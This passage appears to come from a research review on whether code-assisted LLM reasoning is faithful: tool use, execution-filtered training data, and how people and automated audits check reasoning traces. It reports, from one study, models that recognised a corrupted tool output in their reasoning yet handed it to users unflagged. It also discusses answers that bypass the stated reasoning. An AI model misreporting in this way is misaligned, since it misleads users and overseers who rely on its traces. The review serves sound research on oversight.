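A multiple-choice question asks for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. One option gives 98,770, another gives the formula C(85, 3), and the correct option is that both are right. Before using any tool, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.99. It then runs Python, which prints 98,770 for both C(85, 82) and C(85, 3) and confirms that they are equal. The model switches to the option with only the number, on the grounds that a single value is more direct. Its final answer is wrong even though every step the interpreter executed was correct and relevant.

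Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, looked for a pattern in such reversals. They gave three open models Python and a Wikipedia search on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option before and after using a tool. On average, the probability of the right option rose by about 17 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-30B (84,347 tool-use events) but fell by about 8 points (by arithmetic) for Qwen3.5-9B (71,028 events). The harm occurred mainly when a model was already confident in the right option.

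They explain this with log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Let η be the log-odds of the right answer before the tool call and ν the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports. If the model gives the evidence a weight λ between 0 and 1, its new log-odds are

ρ = (1 − λ)η + λν

If evidence supports the right answer with probability 0.6 and is given a weight of one half, it raises a model's probability for the right answer from 0.3 to about 0.45, but lowers it from 0.9 to about 0.79. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best weight is zero if η is at least as high as the average ν the tool provides.

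The formula replaces part of the model's belief with the tool's evidence instead of adding the evidence to that belief. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer and then gets weak evidence for it from an independent source should become more confident, not less. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of how a model goes wrong than as a rule for weighing evidence.

The results fit the description. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.2% of events where η exceeded an estimate of ν, and in 0.5% of the rest. Some difference is inevitable, because a model that starts out right has more room to get worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore shuffled the changes in log-odds among the events. After shuffling, the probability fell from above to below one half in 6.1% of the high-η events, compared with 15.3% in the unshuffled data. Shuffling only among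 questions of similar difficulty gave 10.2%, so chance and difficulty account for much of the effect but not all.

GPT-5 classified the evidence in 13,390 tool-assisted traces, 5,725 of which ended in a wrong answer. In these wrong traces, the evidence appeared to support the answer in 36.6% of cases, contradicted it in 34.3%, and was irrelevant in 27.1%. When the evidence was contradictory or irrelevant, the model still gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8 in 98.2% of cases. Zhao and colleagues report these shares only for wrong traces, so the figures don't show whether the evidence appears to support wrong answers less often than right ones.

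Three experts then read 240 wrong traces, 80 from each model, to identify what had gone wrong. The table gives the majority labels.

| What happened after the tool call | Share of 240 traces |
|---|---|
| The output contradicted the answer, and the model absorbed it anyway | 34.6% |
| The output was irrelevant, and the model made it into support | 24.6% |
| The output was incomplete, and the model took it at face value | 15.4% |
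| The output was correct, and the model misread what it meant for the options | 15.0% |
| Unclear | 10.4% |

The experts agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.485, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the models differed widely. Outputs were contradictory in 55.0% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's traces but only 16.2% of those from a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Still, in well over half of the traces, the output did not justify the model's answer.

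These labels again describe whether the output justifies the answer, not how much the model depended on it. A model that misreads a correct output may still have depended on it heavily, as the one that chose 98,770 seems to have done. Another experiment in the study tests dependence more directly, though without running a tool. Annotators reduced each harmful trace to one misleading claim, and the researchers showed it to a model that had been confident and right. They kept the claim's wording fixed and changed only how it was introduced.

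| How the claim was introduced | Answers that changed, average of three models |
|---|---|
| As something the model's earlier reasoning might have overlooked | 69.2% |
| As a report from an external tool | 49.8% |
| As additional reference information | 44.1% |
| As a tool report, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 19.1% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers selected claims that had already misled Qwen3-Coder-30B, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. A trace that cites an output as the reason for an answer omits part of what influenced the model, since the same content under another label would often have led to a different answer.

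As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues run the model once with tools and once without, and give more weight to the run whose final probability is concentrated on fewer options. This raised overall accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points across the three models, compared with choosing at random when the two runs disagree. Whenever the answer from the run without tools is chosen, it comes with no executed step, as with the routers that compare two finished solutions.

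### Irrelevant crops and right answers

When asked about a small object in a large photograph, some agents write Python code to crop the image, then look at the crop and answer. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found agents that cropped the wrong part of the picture but still answered correctly.

To measure how often this happened, they gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. They called a response faithful if at least one crop did. On V*, a benchmark of such visual searches, 57% of correct answers from an agent called DeepEyes were faithful, compared with 43% from another agent, Pixel-Reasoner. A third agent, Thyme, seldom cropped anything and often reasoned as though it had a cropped image without running the code to make one.

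The measure tests whether the code's output is relevant to the question, but not whether the answer depends on that output. An agent may crop the right object and still answer from the full photograph, which remains in its input. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second test, in which they spoiled every image the code returned. The table combines the results of the two tests for V*, and the third column is calculated from them.

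| Agent | Correct answers | Correct answers with a relevant crop | Answers that changed when the crops were masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 82.7% | 8% | Not tested |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 43% | 2.1% |
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 59% | 5.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 80% | 9.6% |

CodeV is the agent that Hou and colleagues trained to use its crops properly. It began by imitating 333,000 examples of code that operates on images, then learned by reinforcement from a reward with two parts:

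*R* = *w*<sub>acc</sub> × *r*<sub>acc</sub> + *w*<sub>tool</sub> × *r*<sub>tool</sub>

Here *r*<sub>acc</sub> scores the final answer, and *r*<sub>tool</sub>, which has a smaller weight, is the average score of the tool outputs. A separate model judges whether each output provides useful evidence for the question. It sees the question and the output but not the agent's code or reasoning, so the agent can't earn the reward by describing a useless crop persuasively. Very large crops usually score badly, and obvious misuse of the tools earns a penalty. On questions that need no visual search, the tool score stays near zero, so the agent gains almost nothing from unnecessary crops.

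This reward favours the response with the relevant crop when two responses are both correct, and it also improved accuracy. With a reward for accuracy alone, the agent increasingly answered in text and averaged 67.5% on perception benchmarks, compared with 69.7% for CodeV. Some of the rise in relevant crops is expected from the design, because the training judge and GPT-4o answer nearly the same question. Relevant crops were also less common on much larger images. On HRBench-8K, only about 19% of CodeV's correct answers came with one, although this was still higher than for the other agents.

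Masking the crops changed CodeV's written reasoning in 85.9% of cases and its later tool use in 48.9%, but its answer in only 9.6%. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools. That seems right for the reasoning text, but the evidence is much weaker for the answers, since so few changed. They noticed that when a crop was useless, CodeV often switched to another route, such as answering directly. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the agent ignored the crop in the original run, because it might have used the crop when it had one and the full photograph when it didn't. Withholding the full photograph after the first crop would rule this out, but it would also prevent the agent from recovering after a bad crop.

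### When an agent is right to override its code

Requiring an agent's answer to equal its code's output would stop it from ignoring correct outputs, but whether this is wise depends on how often the output is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the case where the output is always wrong. They had 14 models evaluate 300 arithmetic expressions with a code executor. After each successful run, they multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

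The models gave the corrupted value as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could usually solve without a tool. GPT-5.4-nano, which got 93.6% right unaided, abandoned the correct answer on 60.2% of the problems it could solve, while Meta's Muse Glimmer did so on only 4.7%. Factors between 2 and 101 produce much more obvious errors, but the models still adopted 24.5% of them.

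Corrupting the code's output is an intervention test of whether the agent's answer follows from it. An agent whose answers always followed its outputs would adopt every corrupted value, so it would be faithful to its code but wrong on every test. A low adoption rate doesn't prove that an agent bypasses its code's output, because the model may read the output carefully and reject it for a good reason.

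Xu and colleagues' agents relied too little on the output of their code, while Yang and colleagues' models relied on it too much. These results are compatible because Xu and colleagues counted conflicts among wrong answers, and their agents sometimes ran code only to check an answer they had already reached. In Yang and colleagues' study, the whole task was a calculation, which people expect an interpreter to get right.

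Interpreters seldom corrupt numbers, so when an agent has reason to doubt an output, it is usually because the program answers the wrong question. The agent can correct the program and run it again, so that the new answer also comes from executed code. If it writes down a different number instead, the answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from the code's output, and the faulty program stays in the trace.

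Forcing the answer to equal the output would have corrected the 18 in the problem about the curve, but it would have led to the same mistake the model made in the question about choosing 82 items from 85. The output there was 98,770, and the correct option stated more than that. Some evidence suggests that forcing a match lowers accuracy overall. When Xu and colleagues set their threshold so low that the system told agents to trust every result, average accuracy fell significantly. That instruction also pushes agents to answer immediately, so part of the drop may come from agents stopping after a first exploratory program. Somov and colleagues likewise found that handing the last step to a tool lowered accuracy on most of their tasks.

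A less drastic option is to let the agent answer freely and have the system compare its answer with the code's last output, marking any difference for the reader. Agents can't be relied on to flag these differences themselves. Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which a model questioned an output and stated the correct value, then gave the user the corrupted one with no warning. However, asking models to verify results before using them made them adopt corrupted outputs less often, while largely preserving accuracy when the tool was correct.

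A mark of this kind would have flagged the 18 but not the corrupted values, where the answer and the output agreed. A match doesn't prove that the answer came from the output. The mark would appear on every exploratory trace like the one about the two cubic equations, which would be accurate, since no program had produced the answer.

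## Training on code-based reasoning filtered by execution

Developers can also use an interpreter to choose a model's training examples. Typically, a large model (the teacher) writes solutions as programs and an interpreter runs them. The developers discard the programs that fail and train a smaller model (the student) on the rest. Gou and colleagues selected ToRA's training traces in much this way. Some students write programs for an interpreter to run. Others learn from solutions that a model has turned back into text, and they answer in text without an interpreter.

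The number of faulty samples this filtering removes depends on what the developers check. In one GSM8K question, for example, a robe needs 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, for a total of 3 bolts.

| Requirement | Sample it rules out | Faulty sample it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | A program with a missing bracket | A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 |
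| The program returns the known answer | The program that returns 4 | A program that makes the white fibre one bolt less than the blue and returns 3 |
| The text takes its values from a record of the run | Text that miscalculates half of 2 | Text that accurately describes the "one bolt less" program |

None of these requirements compares the program's reasoning with the question.

### Small students that write programs

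An early example is *PaD* (2023), in which Zhu, Qi and colleagues used program-aided distillation to teach arithmetic to very small models. They had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo write Python programs for the GSM8K training questions, and kept those that ran and returned the known answer. This left about 5,900 programs, on which they trained versions of the code model CodeT5 with 60 to 770 million parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on 7,400 free-form solutions from gpt-3.5-turbo.

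The largest student scored 21.7% on GSM8K after learning from programs and 13.5% after learning from text. On SVAMP, it scored 36.7% and 18.6%, respectively. With about 46,000 programs and some further techniques, it reached 44.9% on GSM8K, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 28.1% to 1.9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a small model can master only a few skills at a time.

This comparison can't show how much the filter contributed. The student that learned from programs also used Python for arithmetic during the test, and Zhu and colleagues report no student trained on unfiltered programs. The "one bolt less" program contradicts their claim that a wrong step can never produce the right answer and that checking the answer therefore exposes every faulty program. They themselves criticize free-form solutions for often reaching right answers through faulty steps, and writing the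 steps in Python doesn't prevent this.

An interpreter runs the student's programs, so the student's answers have the same guarantee as those in Faithful Chain-of-Thought. They would have it even if Zhu and colleagues had trained the student on unfiltered programs.

### Turning programs back into text

Lin, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning*, used programs to produce training text on a much larger scale. Their method, Caco, has five stages:

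1. Qwen2.5-72B writes Python programs for problems that mostly have known answers. About 146,000 of them run, return the right result and follow a fixed layout.
2. A smaller model trains on these programs alone, without the problems, and then writes about 5.3 million new ones.
3. An interpreter runs the new programs. A program stays if it finishes within ten seconds, has at least six lines of code and uses all its inputs. About 4.6 million remain.
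4. Another model, Qwen3-8B, writes a problem to fit each program, then solves that problem in text without seeing the program.
5. A sample stays if the text reaches the same answer as the program and a further model, Qwen3-32B, judges that the two follow the same logic. About 1.3 million remain.

One of the original programs computes the average roll of a loaded die that lands on 6 half the time. From programs like this, the smaller model learned to write variations, such as one that adds up several rolls. Nobody knows the right answers to the new problems in advance, so the last stage relies on agreement. If *s* is the text and *c* the program, a sample stays only if

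answer(*s*) = run(*c*) and judge(*s*, *c*) = "yes"

Lin and colleagues withheld the program from the model in stage 4 because it wrote worse solutions when given one. This also makes agreement between the solution's answer and the program's output more informative. If Qwen3-8B had written a problem that didn't match the program, solving the problem would usually give a different answer from running the program. Comparing the two answers therefore tests whether the problem matches the program, which an interpreter can't do by itself. However, no interpreter runs the written steps, and only the judge, another language model, compares them with the program.

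Lin and colleagues train the students on the problems and the text, but not the programs. The table shows the students' average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of mathematics problems, which they attempted without tools.

| Student | Best earlier dataset | 300,000 texts by Qwen2.5-72B | 300,000 Caco samples | 1.3 million Caco samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 49.4 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 57.1 |
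| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.8 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 57.3 |

The gains over earlier datasets are large, but they don't all come from code. The second column shows scores for students trained on Qwen2.5-72B's text answers to the original questions. With the same number of samples, Caco scored only 2.1 points higher for one student and 0.7 for the other. The two datasets differ in writer as well as method, because Qwen3-8B wrote the text in Caco's samples, although Lin and colleagues present the comparison as holding the teacher constant. Caco's clearer advantage is that it can keep producing new problems after the original ones run out.

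### Writing text from a record of the run

Caco uses execution only to check a program's output. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, also used the program's intermediate values. They ran existing Python programs with a debugging tool that records each line as it runs and each variable as it changes. For example, one program converts 100 to base 7. It divides by 7 twice, getting 14 and then 2, and then builds up the digits as "2", "20" and "202".

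Qwen3-32B rewrote about 15,000 such records as ordinary prose, under instructions to use the exact values. A student model then learned to write the prose and the output from the question, the program and its input, in effect simulating the program in words. The table compares this method with other ways of training on the same source, using average accuracy in percent on seven tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning.

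| What the student learned to write | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| A program for each question | 47.2 | 45.7 |
| The raw record of the run | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Prose by Qwen3-32B without the record (CodeI/O) | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Prose by Qwen3-32B from the record | 58.5 | 61.5 |

The last two rows are the best comparison, because the same model wrote both sets of prose. For CodeI/O, an earlier method, Qwen3-32B had to work out on its own what the program would do and received feedback only on whether its output was right. Using the record raised average accuracy by 1.6 points for the smaller student and 3.7 for the larger. But about 3 of the 3.7 points come from a single coding test, on which training with CodeI/O had made the larger student worse. On the other six tests, that student's accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points.

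The record made a larger difference to the quality of the training text. Jung and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in the intermediate steps of 200 samples. It found none in 91.5% of the samples written from a record, compared with 73.0% for CodeI/O. The final outputs were right in 98.3% of the samples written from a record and 87.3% of the CodeI/O samples. If these rates hold for the full datasets, at least 14% of the CodeI/O samples (87.3 − 73.0) and at least about 7% of those written from a record combine a right answer with a faulty step.

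In one CodeI/O sample, the task is to list every ordering of the letters in "hrf". The prose reasoning contains "rhn" where it should have "rhf", but its final list contains "rhf". This sample would pass a check of its final answer, even though the "rhf" in the list cannot have come from the step above it.

Prose written from a record of a program's run raises a different problem for faithfulness. The instructions tell Qwen3-32B to pretend that it has no record and is working through the code by itself, because the student will have no record to refer to when it answers. The student therefore learns from text that describes the run accurately but misrepresents how Qwen3-32B knew the values.

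### Whether the filter is what helps

Few studies compare a student trained on filtered samples with one trained on unfiltered samples. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) did so in *OpenCodeReasoning*, using programming contest problems. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about each problem in text and then wrote a Python solution. The researchers ran the solutions against each problem's tests and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections of the samples. The last two columns give the student's accuracy in percent on two benchmarks of contest problems.

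| Training samples | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Solutions that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Solutions that failed every test | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The student model trained on failed solutions beat the one trained on correct solutions by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, but by only 0.2 on CodeContests. The student trained on all the solutions did best, but it also had about three times as much data.

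Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder problems, which probably explains much of the result. Suppose a teacher attempts an easy problem and a hard one ten times each, and succeeds nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. Filtering cuts the hard problem's share of the samples from half to one in ten. The student then trains on a higher proportion of correct solutions but gets much less practice with difficult reasoning. Comparing students trained on passing and failing solutions to the same problems would separate these effects, but the experiment didn't include this comparison.

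DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in ordinary text, and the tests checked only the program it gave as its answer. A program can follow a long stretch of sound reasoning and still fail every test because it misreads the input format, and discarding the solution discards that reasoning too. In program-aided distillation, the program is the reasoning, so a failed test is better evidence that the reasoning is wrong.

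The evidence for filtering comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained a Llama model on 100,000 Caco samples with and without the final checks. Average accuracy was 21.8% with the checks and 20.8% without. This one-point difference is weak support because both scores are surprisingly low compared with the 46.7% that Llama 3 8B scored after training on 109,000 of the original problems.

Sample quality also improved only modestly. Qwen3-32B judged 93% of the checked samples correct, compared with 88% of the unchecked ones. The model had also helped select the checked samples, so its judgement isn't independent. Even by this measure, about 7% of the checked samples are wrong, although Lin and colleagues say their process ensures correct solutions.

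The final stage also discarded almost three quarters of the 4.6 million candidate samples. If 88% of the candidates were correct, only 1.2 million of about 4 million correct samples remain in the final dataset. The checks would therefore have removed roughly 70% of the correct samples to reduce the share of incorrect ones from 12% to 7%. Some of the discarded samples probably had correct text but a problem that didn't match the program.

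These results don't necessarily conflict, because filtering is more likely to help when it removes defective problems than when it removes difficult ones. People wrote the contest problems, so a failed solution usually means the problem was hard. Caco's problems were generated by a model, and Qwen3-32B judged 9% of the unchecked ones unsolvable but only 3% of the checked ones.

The choice of teacher may matter more than either. Lin and colleagues also trained student models on 300,000 solutions, made by sampling several answers per question and keeping only the correct ones, as in an earlier self-improvement method. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.6% after this training, compared with 65.5% after training on texts from Qwen2.5-72B, whose answers they don't mention checking.

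### Right answers from wrong programs

Wrong programs are particularly likely to produce right answers to questions about photographs, because many of these questions have only two possible answers and a program can often get the right one by chance. In visual programming, a language model writes a program that calls other models to find objects, identify colours and so on. Shlapentokh-Rothman, Wang and Hoiem (2024), in *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation*, had GPT-4o-mini write such programs, kept those that gave the known answer and trained models of up to a billion parameters on them.

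One of the faulty programs they describe answers the question "Is the blue toy small?" by checking whether a toy is small, without looking for a blue one. If every toy in the photograph is small, the program correctly returns "yes", so a filter would keep it. The student could learn from this program to ignore colours, and would then answer wrongly when a photograph showed a large blue toy next to a small red one.

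Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues warn that wrong programs can return right answers, but don't report how often this happened. They also show that sound programs commonly returned wrong answers. They read GPT-4o-mini's programs for 100 questions from each of two datasets and compared the share of sound programs with the share of right answers.

| Dataset | Sound programs | Right answers | Sound programs with a wrong answer (arithmetic) |
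|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 85% | 43.1% | At least 49% |
| VQAv2 | 93% | 60.3% | At least 35% |

The last column is approximate because the answers come from much larger samples of questions. It suggests that filtering by answer would discard a third to a half of the sound programs. Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues attribute most of the wrong answers to the visual models and the functions that call them. A correct program can look up the colour of a car and still return the wrong colour because the visual model misidentifies it. The interpreter executes the call, but the result is the visual model's prediction, so it is no more certain than a simulated step in Chain of Code.

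The share of errors caused by the program itself varies by system. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes 58% of errors in a preliminary evaluation to the program's logic. *PropTest* (2024) addresses part of this problem by generating tests for properties a valid answer should have, such as the right type. Those tests would reject a program that returned a number when the question asked for a colour, but would accept the program about the toy.

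### What the student's own text guarantees

Students that reason in text, such as those trained on Caco or on records, have no guarantee of faithfulness by construction, even if every training sample was perfect. Execution helped select or write their training samples, but no interpreter runs when they produce their own answers. For example, *Visual Program Distillation* (2023) describes its training text as faithful because it comes from executed programs, but that description doesn't automatically apply to what a student writes about a new photograph.

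The training objective shows why. A student learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce

−Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(*w*<sub>t</sub> | *Q*, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>t−1</sub>)

where *w*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* in the training text. This makes both the steps and the answer more probable. The objective doesn't specify whether the student should get the answer from the steps or from the question, so training on better steps could leave bypass in place and only make the text more convincing.

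An intervention test could show whether this happens. In the base 7 example, a researcher could change the first result from 14 to 15 and have the student continue. The student would answer 212 if it followed the altered step, but still answer 202 if it went back to the question.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Jung and colleagues report a test like this on their student models. They measured accuracy and the correctness of the training samples. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) notes that earlier studies that trained models on the steps of formal procedures did not explicitly analyse even whether the models' own steps were correct.

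Cleaner training data might make students rely more on the steps they write, because corrupted steps led the tiny models in the modulo 97 experiments to skip their own. Taking the steps from a record of the run reduces the number of samples with right answers and wrong steps, but accuracy can't show whether students then rely more on their steps. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studied a different kind of training, fine-tuning four reasoning models on ordinary questions and answers without reasoning. The models still gave plausible answers but often stopped producing valid reasoning traces.

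Other training methods directly target how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues describe one that penalises a model if its answer stays the same after someone alters its reasoning, and another that uses interventions to make important steps influence the answer. The second improved accuracy on GSM8K. Somov and colleagues' preference training had a similar aim, with mixed results. Executed programs could supply correct steps for such methods, and rerunning a program with an altered value can show how the answer should change.

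## Whether partial guarantees help those who check the reasoning

Every hybrid design leaves some steps or answers without a guarantee, so an overseer (a person or automated monitor that reads the reasoning trace) still has to check them. A partial guarantee should make this easier because an interpreter has already executed some of the steps, but the benefit depends on where the mistakes are and how overseers react to seeing code.

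### The arguments on each side

For the contract about the late machine, an overseer can rerun the program and get €4,800 again in under a second. This confirms all the calculations without relying on the model, so the overseer can spend the remaining time checking the reasons and values that the model supplied. In a free-form trace, the calculations could be wrong too, so the overseer would have to check them as well or trust the model.

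Executed code also makes it easy to see what a step contributes. The overseer can change `clause_applies` from `True` to `False`, rerun the program and see how much money depends on that value. With free text, the overseer would have to ask the model to rewrite everything after the change, and Somov and colleagues found that models often fail to apply such corrections.

The main objection is that the calculations may have been the part of the reasoning that least needed checking. Rerunning the contract program can't settle whether the strike counts as an excuse. If the free steps decide the answer, the overseer has as much difficult work as before.

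Visible code might also lead overseers to trust parts of the reasoning that it doesn't cover. A legal argument followed by a working program and an exact figure may look more reliable than the argument alone, even though the program doesn't support the argument. An overseer could then read the argument less carefully than they would without the code. Zhao and colleagues' study of tool evidence showed that wrong traces that look well supported are common enough for this to matter.

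### An illustration with ten minutes per trace

In an example with invented numbers, a checker has ten minutes to review a 20-step trace. The model calculates in 14 steps and makes a choice in the other 6, such as which formula to use or whether a clause applies. There are 100 such traces, and each contains one wrong step if the model does all the work in free text. In the hybrid version, an interpreter executes the 14 calculations in each trace, which removes any errors in them.

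Suppose the error is equally likely to be in any step, and each step takes a minute to check. With free text, the checker gets through half the steps and finds half the errors. With the hybrid, the interpreter prevents 70 of the 100 errors, and the checker has time to examine all six choices and find the other 30.

Now suppose the model never miscalculates, the checker knows this, and each choice takes five minutes to check. The checker can examine only two of the six choices, whether or not an interpreter did the calculations.

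| Where the errors are | Trace | Prevented | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In any step | Free text | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| In any step | Hybrid | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Only in the choices | Free text | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Only in the choices | Hybrid | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Only in the choices | Hybrid, and the code persuades the checker to stop after one choice | 0 | 17 | 83 |

The partial guarantee helps the checker a great deal under the first assumption and not at all under the second, and it does harm if it leads the checker to stop early. Researchers have some evidence about where real errors occur and about how people respond to different kinds of trace, but much less about the two together.

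### Which errors go with wrong answers

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning in the style of Program Trace Prompting, as typed steps that no interpreter runs. The format didn't reduce accuracy on their main tasks, calculating medical scores from a patient's notes. The model got 83.6% right when the prompt supplied a formula and 43.2% when it supplied a list of rules, compared with 75.9% and 38.4% for the same base model trained to reason in ordinary text.

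The typed steps allow automatic checks, which Leng and colleagues call audits. For example, if the model lists five rules but the trace contains only four `evaluate_rule` steps, the model has skipped a rule. A short query can count the rules and the steps. The table shows some of the audits they wrote by hand.

| Task and audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy of traces that failed | Accuracy of traces that passed |
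|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas: the arithmetic is correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |
| Formulas: the result has the right layout | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Rules: each rule has an evaluation step | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: the rule scores add up | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |

The first row supports the sceptics' view. Nearly half the traces contained arithmetic that failed a check in Python, yet they reached the right answer as often as the other traces. This is partly because the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, while the audit required exact equality. Executing the arithmetic would have made it exact, but would not have made many more answers right.

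The last row suggests the opposite. An interpreter adds up rule scores perfectly, and traces with wrong sums were much less accurate. Harder cases may produce both wrong sums and wrong answers, so fixing the sums wouldn't necessarily recover all 22 points. But wrong sums were the most common failure on the rules task, and execution would have prevented them.

A program that skips a rule still runs, so executing it wouldn't reveal the omission. The audit does reveal it, so typed steps can help an overseer catch omissions that execution misses. But passing the audit is weak reassurance. Of the traces whose rule scores added up, 52% still had the wrong answer, and by calculation the audit flagged only about a quarter of all wrong answers on the task.

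Writing audits by hand takes work for each new task, so Leng and colleagues also tried learning them from the traces. They reduced each trace to its sequence of step names, fitted a statistical model to those sequences, and treated improbable sequences as suspicious. On the rules task, accuracy was 32% for the third of traces that one such model ranked least typical and 57% for the third it ranked most typical. But unusual traces aren't always less accurate. For traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same task, the most typical third tended to be less accurate than the least typical third, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

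Both kinds of audit test whether a trace follows a procedure, but neither rules out bypass. A model could evaluate every rule in the proper order and still take its answer directly from the patient's notes.

### People checking code and text

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled comparison of code and text in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four explanation formats. Each student read ten explanations of GSM8K problems, judged whether each was correct, and identified the faulty step in any they judged incorrect. Nine of the ten contained a deliberate error.

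| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The pseudo-code beat plain text by nine points, but most of that gain probably came from the interface. All three interactive formats put a summary of the problem beside the explanation, gave each variable its own colour and had buttons for going through the steps. Text with these features did almost as well as pseudo-code, and the differences among the interactive formats weren't statistically significant. (The paper also prints the same test statistic for judgements, faulty steps and times, which is probably a mistake.)

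The students didn't see executed steps either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had converted the same explanations, errors included, into each format, so a line of pseudo-code could show a wrong sum that no interpreter would have produced. The experiment tests whether reasoning that looks like code is easier to check, but a partial guarantee would remove some of the errors the students were trying to find.

It also provides little evidence about over-reliance. Nine of the ten explanations were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. The interactive formats may have made students better at telling good reasoning from bad, or just more suspicious, and one correct explanation per student isn't enough to tell which.

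In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured error detection and trust separately, but none of the reasoning formats they tested was a program. Fifty participants compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning, including an ordinary chain-of-thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller questions. To keep answer quality from affecting the comparison, the researchers used only the 27 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats. They then inserted one error into each of 42 traces.

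Participants preferred the plans and the smaller questions, but found errors more easily in the plain chain-of-thought. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms on correct traces, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were little willing to verify it. A program is also highly structured, so it could have the same effects, but this is a guess, since code differs from a plan in many ways and an overseer can run it.

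Other studies support the worry about trust more generally. *HoT* (2025) highlights the facts in a question that support each step of the reasoning. People with at most two minutes per question checked the answers in nearly 25% less time with the highlights, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking factual claims were right only 35% of the time when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, compared with 49% with no help and 54% with retrieved passages to read. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones, so they apparently weren't more cautious with the wrong ones.

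In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who noticed the flaw in a chain of reasoning reported much less trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people did when the reasoning was sound. Omitted steps were the hardest errors to detect. This matters for programs because an interpreter raises an error for an omitted step only if a later line needs its result.

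The free-form part of a trace can also be hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports user studies in which participants rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning as the least interpretable of four kinds of trace and the most demanding to follow. They gave better ratings to summaries of the same reasoning and to correct traces generated by an algorithm. If an interpreter handles the calculations, the overseer may be left to check mostly prose like R1's.

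Software can help readers check that prose. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built ReasonDiag (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026), which splits a trace into sentences, searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and translates logical steps into code for the solver Z3. It then displays the suspicious steps and the later steps that depend on them. As usual, a language model does the translation, so the solver's verdict can be wrong if the translation is.

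Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it in interviews afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings averaged 6.25 for helping them locate wrong steps and 6.00 for helping them judge whether a solution was correct. These ratings are opinions, and Chen and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't report how many errors the participants found, so the study doesn't show that the tool improves checking.

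Chen and colleagues tested the ReasonDiag software itself on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found about 80% of the wrong sentences, averaged over the traces, but only about 31% of its warnings were right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its warnings were right. An overseer using ReasonDiag would miss fewer errors than one using GPT-5 but spend more time on false alarms. Chen and colleagues consider this worthwhile because investigating a short list of suspects takes less time than searching the whole trace. The benefit depends on the overseer continuing to take warnings seriously even though about two-thirds of them are wrong.

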